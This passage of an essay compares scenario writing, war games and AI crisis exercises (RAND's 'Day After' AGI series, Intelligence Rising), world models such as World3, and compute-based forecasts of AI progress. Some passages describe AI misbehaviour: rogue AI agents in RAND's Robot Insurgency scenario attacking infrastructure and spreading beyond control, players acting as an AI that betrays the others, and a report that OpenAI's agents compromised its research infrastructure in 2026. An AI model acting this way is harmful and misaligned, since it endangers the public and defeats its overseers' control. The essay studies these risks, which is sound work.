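A documented but indirect path leads from Kahn to the Centre for Future Generations. Wack took Kahn's scenario method to Shell, and the Centre names Shell's 2025 energy scenarios among its models. The Centre also names a recent RAND study of future technology as a model, says that Delphi inspired its use of experts, and cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

The evidence is weaker for *AI 2027*. It lists its sources as trends, war games, expert comments, experience at OpenAI and earlier successful forecasts, but does not include Kahn among them. Its authors have several links to today's RAND. They use its scale of security levels, Lifland ranks first on its forecasting leaderboard, and Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for his comments. But Kahn left RAND in 1961, and these links don't show that the authors learned to write scenarios from him.

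AI 2027's case for writing scenarios closely resembles Kahn's. Kahn said that writing a scenario forces analysts to face details they would otherwise avoid, and AI 2027 reports that the project "forced" Kokotajlo and his co-authors to be more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI. It also compares their task to predicting a third world war. But Kahn may not have influenced them, since the resemblance could arise simply because both were writing about events without precedent.

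## War games and AI crisis exercises

In a war game, different people decide for each side and can surprise one another and the game's designer, whereas a scenario's writer decides what every character does. RAND's staff played political games of this kind in the 1950s, and RAND now runs crisis exercises about AGI. Researchers elsewhere have also built AI games, most of them tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies or other actors as events unfold.

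### Two Cold War games

In 1954 RAND's mathematicians, with help from Olaf Helmer, built a game about the entire Cold War. The players jointly managed 19 countries with very simple economies, and could trade, form alliances, sabotage each other or go to war. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history based on RAND's archives, Helmer hoped the outcome would be "usable to predict the consequences of U.S. strategy". He wanted political experts to supply data for the model but not to use their intuition during play.

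The players were quick to use nuclear weapons. In one round the American and Soviet players began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, playing an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. The final round ended in atomic war after about two years of game time.

RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous. They built a rival game and defiantly gave it the same name, the Cold War Game. Two of its designers described it in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959). Each team played the government of a real country, and every player had spent time in that country and knew many members of its ruling groups.

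Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran similar games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained RAND's procedure to the US Army War College in a lecture, *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959). A team submitted each move in writing to the umpires, who ruled on whether it was plausible before it took effect. A second group, called "nature", introduced events that no player controlled, such as a crisis on another continent, and livened up slow play. Some of the games had only two or three teams, so the umpires also had to act for every other country. RAND's staff soon stopped giving political and economic factors numerical scores because they thought the scores oversimplified the world.

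The post-mortem mattered as much as the game. Bloomfield advised organisers to have each team write down, before anyone moved, its goals, its view of the situation and how it expected events to unfold. Afterwards, the players could see which of their assumptions had failed.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison later wrote that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised, and afterwards they judged real foreign policy differently.

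*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions, whereas the mathematicians reduced the dead to percentages. This may be right, but the two games also had different players, rules and umpires. The mathematicians' damage table suggests a simpler explanation. Except at the highest level of attack, a country that had not yet been hit that year could destroy 50% of a fresh target's capital and 30% of its population, while a country striking back could destroy only 30% and 15%. Anyone who noticed this had a good reason to strike first, whatever they felt. In the other game, an umpire could reject a nuclear strike as implausible.

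### Why RAND's staff doubted that games could predict

Goldhamer and Speier saw political games as useful for educating players, testing a strategy before it was used, and finding problems that needed more research, but they did not list prediction as a use. Bloomfield called the idea that games could predict the future "the ultimate temerity". Americans, raised in a different culture, might not react as Soviet leaders would, however well they acted the part. He suggested, not very seriously, that players learn Stanislavsky's acting method.

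In 1964 three people at RAND argued about crisis games in drafts sent through the internal mail. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that one of them, Robert Levine, thought the exchange was still relevant enough to republish in 1991. Levine complained that games combined "ersatz history" with "ersatz people", meaning invented events and players who did not think like the leaders they portrayed. Players might come to believe that the crisis they had played was more likely than any they had not, and officials might treat a game's result as evidence for a policy.

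William Jones replied that a game could start from today's newspaper and add only tomorrow's equipment, which was at least better than refighting the last war. The economist Thomas Schelling defended games on different grounds. He reserved the word for exercises with at least two separate groups of decision-makers who didn't know each other's plans, because real misunderstandings and failed threats could occur only under those conditions. Someone who draws a picture with a hidden face can't judge how hard the face is to find, and has to show the picture to somebody else to find out. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* quotes Schelling's more general point that nobody can draw up "a list of things that would never occur to him".

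### The Day After, old and new

In the early 1990s, Roger Molander and colleagues at RAND devised an exercise called "The Day After", first used to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Players advised the president during a crisis in the near future, and then again after it had become much worse. They returned to the present, the "day before", and decided what the government should do to prevent the crisis or prepare better for it. RAND ran the exercise many times around Washington, at first to learn what schools of opinion existed among policymakers. A later version dealt with attacks on computer networks.

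RAND has reused the name and format of its "Day After" exercises for AGI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND researchers write that their exercises "drew inspiration from the Day After methodology", and they cite a chapter about it in a RAND book from 2003. This is a documented link by almost any standard, but it goes back only to the 1990s. The paper cites nothing older than 1996 and doesn't mention the political games of the 1950s.

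A Day After AGI exercise lasts two hours, and the 10 to 16 players need no preparation. Most groups play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's, a setting close to the one Jones recommended in 1964.

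In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the first turn begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

RAND ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. When they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait, whereas when they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. These responses were hard to combine, but some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have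 compromised. Once they knew about the AI agents, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how, and suggestions ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players also asked for a back channel to China, backup systems for essential services, and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything.

The finding about blame is useful, but the design largely produced it. The designers withheld the attacker's identity and listed uncertainty about it among the first-turn decisions, so players were almost certain to discuss it. The scenario also can't show whether China would help, because nobody plays China. It is not a game by Schelling's definition, because all the players sit on the same committee. RAND has used both "game" and "exercise", but Smith and colleagues mostly say "exercise", which seems right.

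The AGI version also puts less emphasis on the Day After's main purpose, which was to work out what could have been done before the crisis. All players review their first decisions at the end, but only some groups go on to this step. RAND calls it backcasting, a word that more often means working back from a future people want. In the other runs, RAND's analysts infer from their notes what the government should prepare. This may miss concerns that players would raise themselves. The two groups that did work backwards, for example, raised civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in many networked products.

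Other scenarios in the series include *Two Moonshots* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Viral Uplift* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The capabilities proposed after *Viral Uplift* include better biological surveillance and monitoring of how AI spreads. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and said their aim was preparedness, not prediction. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*.

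### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game in Schelling's sense. It grew out of a role-playing exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Ross Gruetzemacher, who led the 2020 Delphi on forecasting AI, helped design it. Its four teams usually represent the United States, China and a large technology company from each country.

Each turn begins with negotiation. Each team then chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the available AI technologies. Teams don't know what the others have chosen, and they can keep their own actions or research secret. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once. Each team has a budget and scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Suppose the Chinese government secretly orders its hackers to steal Alphabet's research, while the US government proposes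 a safety treaty. To decide whether the theft succeeds, the facilitator considers the two sides' cyber power and rolls dice, then tells the Chinese team the result privately. New AI products may also bring "concerns", such as disinformation, and a government that uses one of its next two actions to address one has only one left for anything else.

The game builds towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team creates it, the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe.

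*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. Most teams secretly cheated while denouncing others for cheating, and American companies deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. A team or alliance losing the race often attacked the leader near the end of the game. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games, and military conflict never improved the outcome. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and defections were common. The best endings followed early recognition of the danger, years of trust-building and treaties with strict verification, though even then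 the outcome usually depended on the facilitator's dice roll.

How far these patterns tell us about the world depends on the rules. If several teams build transformative AI in the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe. (The number is invented.) The chance of a good ending is then

- one team: 0.8
- two teams: 0.8² = 0.64
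- three teams: 0.8³ ≈ 0.51

A race with more finishers is therefore more dangerous before anyone has made a decision. This may also be true of real AI development, but the games are not evidence for it because the designers assumed it. They also deliberately made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. The facilitators could still learn from how rarely players in government managed to act early, even though many of them knew the subject well.

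Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, decided whether unusual actions succeeded, and wrote the paper. They compared notes throughout, so their impressions are not independent. They had record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

The paper cites Herman Kahn and a 1965 work by Norman Dalkey on gaming nuclear catastrophes. These citations document a link to RAND, but a weak one, because both appear in a literature review.

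### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises, some of which informed *AI 2027*. Some players represent governments and companies, and usually one represents the AI systems. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, by contrast, no one plays the AI agents, which never communicate, and the groups ended up asking for a psychological analysis of them.

When a person plays the AI, it can deceive or bargain with the other players, who have to decide whether to trust it. But Levine's complaint about "ersatz people" applies more strongly here. An American playing a Soviet minister was at least imitating another human, while someone playing a superhuman AI has nothing comparable to copy and may simply act out a theory of how such systems behave. If the AI betrays everyone, the other players learn how it feels to miss the signs, but not how likely a real system is to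 betray people.

The exercises are also weak evidence for the story in *AI 2027*, because the same team ran the exercises and wrote the story. They were probably more useful for finding steps in the plot that intelligent people refused to take when playing a president or chief executive.

### What a game can show

The strongest argument for games is their value as training. Bloomfield thought their clearest successes were educational, especially for officers and diplomats who knew political pressure mainly from books. An official who has spent two hours failing to decide whom to blame for a cyberattack will probably take the problem more seriously than one who has read a memo about it. Still, most of the evidence comes from players and organisers reporting that they learned a lot. Players can also learn the wrong lesson, since they practise in the designer's world and may mistake its rules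 for those of the real one.

Games can also turn up options and problems that planners have overlooked, and here a single instance is enough. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups proposed responses that required coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed for this. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing such a problem, the chance that at least one of four will notice is

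1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

This is a good reason to run the same exercise many times. But the calculation assumes the groups are independent. If all the players have had similar careers, they may share a blind spot that even a hundred runs will not reveal.

Using games for prediction is much harder to defend, although their results have sometimes been right. War on the Rocks describes American games about Vietnam in the 1960s. In a 1962 game, the team playing the communist side planned to win even if it took years, and the organisers concluded that American troops, once sent, would "be there for some time". Later games with different players and designs produced similar results. These results are impressive, but people remember the games because of how things turned out, as with the successful chess forecast, and nobody has a full list of the games that wrongly predicted wars.

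Greater control would not necessarily solve the problem. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971), by two RAND researchers, describes a dilemma in which critics called free-form games unscientific because nobody could repeat them, but games with rigid rules usually prevented players from exploring alternatives that the designer had left out. RAND's mathematicians had found the same thing in 1954. A game can be repeated exactly only if its rules determine most of what players might do, and then the results mainly reflect the rules. Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising are fairly good evidence of what happens in that game, but a forecaster who turned "defections are common" into a probability that China would break a real treaty would need separate evidence that the players and rules resembled the real governments and their choices.

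### Who gets a seat

The players are an unusual group. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In the third run, 9 of the 12 people playing the president's most senior advisers were junior analysts. At least 39 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has many members who worry about AI. Such players make well-informed moves, but they have often already read the same arguments about AI races and rogue AI.

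Bloomfield's 1958 game about a coup in Poland had teams for groups of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, because he expected the dispute to reach the United Nations. The AI games have fewer teams. The designers of Intelligence Rising tried other teams in early versions and found that players who could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it had little to do and seldom changed the outcome. They concluded that leaving such players out might make little difference.

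The result of this test is partly built into the game, which measures influence mainly by research capacity and state power, so a team without either is bound to look unimportant. Voters, trade unions and courts can block a policy or a building without owning an AI model, but only if the rules let them. In RAND's exercises, two of the four Robot Insurgency groups discussed how to prevent public panic and whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. In both discussions, officials were deciding what to tell the public, whereas in a citizens' workshop the public would have set the questions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has no team in Intelligence Rising, although China can blockade it and it comes up so often that the facilitators list it among the game's recurring features.

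## Computer models of the world and of AI progress

An analyst can change one number in a mathematical model, run it again and see what difference the change made, whereas nobody can replay a war game with the same players and change a single decision. RAND used models this way to compare bomber bases in the 1950s. In the 1970s researchers modelled the world's population and economy, and several groups now model how fast AI will improve. In all three cases, a few uncertain assumptions can determine the result.

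### Where to put the bombers

RAND's best-known systems analysis began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff, the Air Force's planners in Washington, asked how well American bombers would survive an atomic attack. According to a later RAND report, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked for faster results in 1952.

Most American bombers of the time could not reach targets deep in the Soviet Union from the United States and return without refuelling. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four ways around this for the force planned for 1956 to 1961:

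1. fight from bases close to the Soviet Union, as the Air Force intended
2. fight from overseas bases further back
3. fight from the United States and refuel in the air
4. fight from the United States and land briefly overseas to refuel

For each system, they considered the distances from the bases to the targets, to the best places to enter Soviet air defences, to the sources of supply, and to the points from which Soviet forces could attack the bases. They used these distances to estimate what it would cost to extend the bombers' range, how many bombers Soviet fighters would shoot down, and how many would be lost on the ground.

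The Air Force had a good reason to like overseas bases. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952), two of the same analysts suggested that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home. Take 100 bombers, and suppose that each could fly one strike from home or 2.5 from overseas. With no Soviet attack, the overseas force flies 250 strikes and the home force 100. Now suppose a surprise attack destroys 80% of the bombers overseas but only 20% of those at home, where there is more warning. (These percentages are invented.) The strikes left are

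- overseas: 100 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 50
- at home: 100 × 0.8 × 1 = 80

The ranking reverses. The overseas force is better only if more than 32% of it survives, since 0.32 × 2.5 = 0.8.

Wohlstetter's team recommended the fourth system. It kept the bombers at home until they were needed, and was cheaper than buying enough tankers to refuel them all in the air. The Air Force largely adopted it.

The comparison was in dollars, bombers and targets, so it left out some other effects of a base. An American base in Britain or Morocco might reassure an ally or provoke the Soviet Union, and the host government might refuse to let bombers leave during a crisis. Probably no one could have put reliable numbers on these effects. An article Wohlstetter wrote in 1958 had a similar omission. When a general objected to it, Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas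 Bases* that he considered overseas bases indispensable but had dealt with only one of their functions. He wrote that their other "military, political, and economic roles" were outside the article's scope.

The answer was also short-lived. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), two members of the team wrote that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

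### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had led work on a computer later used for American air defence, used the mathematics of control systems to model companies, then cities, and in 1970 the world. The Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists worried about long-term global problems, sponsored a larger version of the world model, called World3. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used World3 for *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

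World3 is built from stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of people, factories or tonnes of ore. Flows change it:

new stock = old stock + inflow − outflow

The stocks affect each other's flows, which creates feedback. Factories produce the machinery for more factories, so industrial growth reinforces itself. Factories also use up ore and cause pollution, which eventually reduces growth. Some of these effects are delayed. For example, a pollutant may take years to reach farmland and more years to do visible harm.

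A small example shows why the delay matters. Suppose a country has 100 factories, and more than 300 would ruin its farmland. Each decade, for every 100 factories it has, it builds 70 and closes 20, so the number of factories grows by half. The country stops this growth as soon as it learns that it has passed the limit.

| Decade | Factories if the damage shows at once | Factories if it shows after two decades |
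|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 225 |
| 3 | 338, growth stops | 338 |
| 4 | 338 | 506 |
| 5 | 338 | 759, growth stops |

With the delay, the country ends up at two and a half times its limit. Doubling the limit to 600 postpones the overshoot by only two decades, and the country stops at about 1,709 factories. In World3, overshooting also damaged the land and used up the resources that people depended on, so population and industry then fell.

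In the "standard run", which continued the trends of 1900 to 1970, the world began to run short of resources in the twenty-first century. Industry collapsed, and population followed. When the MIT team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. They got a stable world only when they stopped the growth of both population and industrial capital and made other changes. They said these runs showed how the system tended to behave and did not predict particular dates.

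### The Sussex critique

Researchers at the University of Sussex published the most thorough early criticism of World3 in a 1973 book, titled *Models of Doom* in its American edition. They objected that the model treated the world as a single unit, relied on thin data, and left out most of the ways prices, politics and invention respond to shortages. When they reran it with available resources and the ability to control pollution improving by one or two per cent a year, the collapse moved far into the future or disappeared.

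Such small percentages can make a large difference because they compound. Suppose the world has enough of a metal to last 100 years at today's rate of use. If use grows at a continuous rate *g*, the supply lasts

*T* = ln(1 + 100*g*) / *g*

years. At 4% growth, that is about 40 years. If better technology reduces the metal needed for each product by 2% a year, total use grows by only 2% and the supply lasts 55 years. If technology saves 6% a year, total use shrinks by 2% a year. All future use then adds up to 50 years' worth at today's rate, so the metal never runs out.

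The MIT team replied that their critics had assumed technology would keep improving exponentially, at no cost and without delay. New mines and filters take capital and time, and solving one shortage may only let growth continue until it runs into another. The team also thought that, beyond the model, the two groups disagreed more fundamentally about whether people could always invent their way past physical limits.

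Both points are fair, and more runs of World3 could not settle the argument, because each team put in the rate of technical progress as an assumption. Later data have not settled it either. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of figures had followed the standard run fairly closely. But World3's main runs look much alike until the early twenty-first century, so a good match up to 2000 is weak evidence about which run the world will follow after that.

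### The Bariloche model

The MIT team presented an early version of their model in Rio de Janeiro in 1970. Some Latin Americans at the meeting objected that the catastrophe had already arrived for much of humanity, in the form of hunger and early death. A group at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina, led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera, built a rival model and published it in 1976.

Herrera's team started from the goal that everyone should have adequate food, housing, education and health care. Their computer model then searched for the division of labour and capital among economic sectors that would raise life expectancy the most. They ran the model separately for the rich countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. They concluded that Latin America and Africa could meet basic needs within about a generation, but Asia ran short of farmland in the model. Elsewhere, the main obstacles were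 social and political rather than physical.

The result depends heavily on how equally income is shared, so redistribution can replace a great deal of growth. Suppose basic needs cost $1,000 a year per person. If income is shared equally, an average income of $1,000 is enough. If the poorer half of the population receives only 20% of all income, its average income is 40% of the overall average, so the overall average must reach $2,500 before the poorer half averages $1,000.

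In *The future of the Western world*, Andersson (2019) calls the disputes after 1972 a "war of models" and considers the Bariloche model the most important rival to *The Limits to Growth*. She says later models divided the world into regions because of demands from Latin America and the Arab world, where critics saw the picture of a single world as Western.

The Bariloche team chose V, the value of each outcome in the expected value formula, before they started. This made their model far more useful than World3 to a government that already shared their goal. But they assumed a society that would redistribute income on a huge scale, and the model could not show how such a society would come about. Critics could reasonably object that the plan had no one to carry it out. The MIT team's stable world had the same difficulty, since somebody would have to persuade billions of people to accept an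 end to growth.

### Forecasting AI from computing power

Compute-centric models forecast AI from the computing power, or compute, used to train and run it. The simplest estimate how much compute a machine would need to match a human brain and when developers will have that much. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to forecast human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

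Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, was the most influential version. She estimated the compute needed to *train* such a machine, using several comparisons with biology. Her central guess was that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches age 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, by which time the brain has performed roughly 10²⁴ operations. Repeating all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted these and other comparisons, allowed for better algorithms and growing budgets, and got a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040.

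The two comparisons differ by 17 powers of ten. If effective compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows tenfold a year, covering that difference takes 17 years. If it grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which is half that pace on a logarithmic scale, it takes 34 years.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI automates some research tasks, which speeds up research and the automation of the remaining tasks. He split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from an AI that could do 20% of them to one that could do all of them. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports that Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

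A basic limit on the feedback is that people still have to do whatever AI cannot. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks almost instantly, and people move to the rest, the work goes

1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast. At 50% the work goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. The last few tasks therefore matter far more than the first few.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project replaced the timeline model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025. The new one uses three main relations:

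- effective compute = training compute × software efficiency
- research effort = research taste × experiment throughput
- growth of software efficiency = research effort × *S*^(1−β)

*S* is software efficiency, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and compute, so a company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for computers to run its tests.

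In the model, AI first takes over coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's settings in the December version, improvements in taste alone were enough to keep progress accelerating in 38% of runs. In many of the others, AI still reached superintelligence, but more slowly.

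The original version estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of task length. In the August 2026 revision, AI Futures added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and gave most weight to the latter. The revision also accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast.

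The programmer method has a simple form. If AI makes programmers *U* times as fast, the useful gain is *U* − 1, and the project's members assume that this gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo combined his estimate of a twofold speed-up today with a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. The weak point is the starting value. With the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported, the same calculation gives 13 months, or September 2027. With the 4% gain at the bottom of METR's study, it gives 44 months, or April 2030.

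Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement should be some evidence for that date, but he chose the inputs to all three himself. The project's members concede that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them without looking at the results first. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the model was too confident. With his settings it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he reduced this to 60%.

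### Does progress speed up or fade?

The equation behind most of these models relates the growth of software to the effort put into it:

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

*R* is research input, which combines labour and compute for experiments, and *a* is a constant. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate or delay one another's work. If people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy chips. But if AI does it, better software also supplies more research labour, which then improves the software further.

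Davidson and Tom Houlden worked out the consequences in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They kept compute constant and assumed that AI had already replaced every human researcher. Each time software doubles, the time to the next doubling is then multiplied by

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* measures how much extra labour speeds up research. At *p* = 0.5, four times as much labour makes research twice as fast. The other number, *r*, is roughly how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

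Suppose the first doubling takes three months and *p* is 0.5.

| Doubling of software | Time if *r* = 2 | Time if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second | 2.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 2.1 months | 6.0 months |
| Fourth | 1.8 months | 8.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 12.0 months |
| Total | 10.9 months | 33.7 months |

In both cases software becomes 32 times as efficient, but progress speeds up in one and slows down in the other. With *r* = 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would take about 19 months. This is impossible, so Davidson and Houlden added a ceiling on how efficient software can become and made *r* fall as software approaches it. They placed the ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the starting point and said this estimate involved a fair amount of guesswork.

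Their range for *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and includes both values in the table. They gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first, and about the same chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year. They gave a 20% chance that ten years of progress would happen in one.

The evidence that *r* exceeds 1 comes from comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. An earlier Forethought paper, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, found that software had probably improved faster, using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort. But companies were also buying far more compute for experiments during those years. If many of the improvements needed that compute, AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests. Davidson and Houlden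 adjusted for this, but their adjustment depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which nobody has observed in a laboratory with a million researchers and no new chips.

### What METR and OpenAI measured in 2026

In 2026 METR and OpenAI published measurements that bear on the assumption of automated research. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

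METR's main evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

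A rough calculation connects the 1.9 to the models. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of past progress came from more compute and half from better software. If the compute half has kept its old pace, the software half must now be moving *x* times as fast, where

0.5 + 0.5*x* = 1.9

so *x* is 2.8. They expected *full* automation to speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Software progress at Anthropic may therefore already be within their range, although people still do a good deal of the research. However, starting from METR's figure of 1.4 gives only 1.8. The index also measures performance on well-specified tasks, which may improve faster than the messier parts of research.

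OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, which can include time that produced nothing useful. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

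The agents are improving quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's later estimate that they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the figure rose from 23% to 46%. But success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The formula for partial automation implies that the tasks agents do badly will increasingly limit the pace of research. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the 46% figure is not the share of research that AI has automated.

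The measurements are strong evidence that AI is accelerating its own development, which was still mostly an assumption when Davidson built his model. They do not yet show whether *r* is above 1. To establish that it is, researchers would have to see successive software improvements arrive faster without a matching increase in compute, but OpenAI notes that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the next few measurements should be more informative.

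### Checking the models

Changing a single input can shift the newer models' results as much as it shifted World3's. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined the first version of the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 adjustable inputs. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reports that one input could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the one before. The other methods in the August revision depend on it much less.

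Kwa then built his own version of the model, roughly as the Sussex team had done with World3. It has eight inputs and more cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates quite all research. Its median date for 99% automation was still 2032. This supports the original model more than the Sussex reruns supported World3, because the main conclusion held in a much simpler version. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work, called his inputs educated guesses, and used the same basic equation for software growth, so an error in that equation would make both models wrong.

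He also thought it was probably impossible to test the model on earlier data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. World3, by contrast, could be fitted to seventy years of history, although matching the past did not show that it could forecast a collapse.

The AI Futures Project has made its model easier to check by putting it online, where anyone can change the inputs. The evidence for those inputs is harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Employee surveys are a poor substitute. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

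Giving outside reviewers access can still change the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Sarma and colleagues want institutions to test models of AI progress with the kind of hostile scrutiny that climate and economic models get, and want those institutions to be independent of the companies whose future the models forecast.

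The new models leave out politics much as the old ones did. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for any deliberate slowdown, and Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risk. These simplifications are defensible, since a forecast of unrestricted progress helps a government decide whether to restrict it. But companies do pause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. When it later restricted work on its Astra model, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, a shift that a modeller who simply subtracted the restricted compute would have missed.

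### Similar equations with different origins

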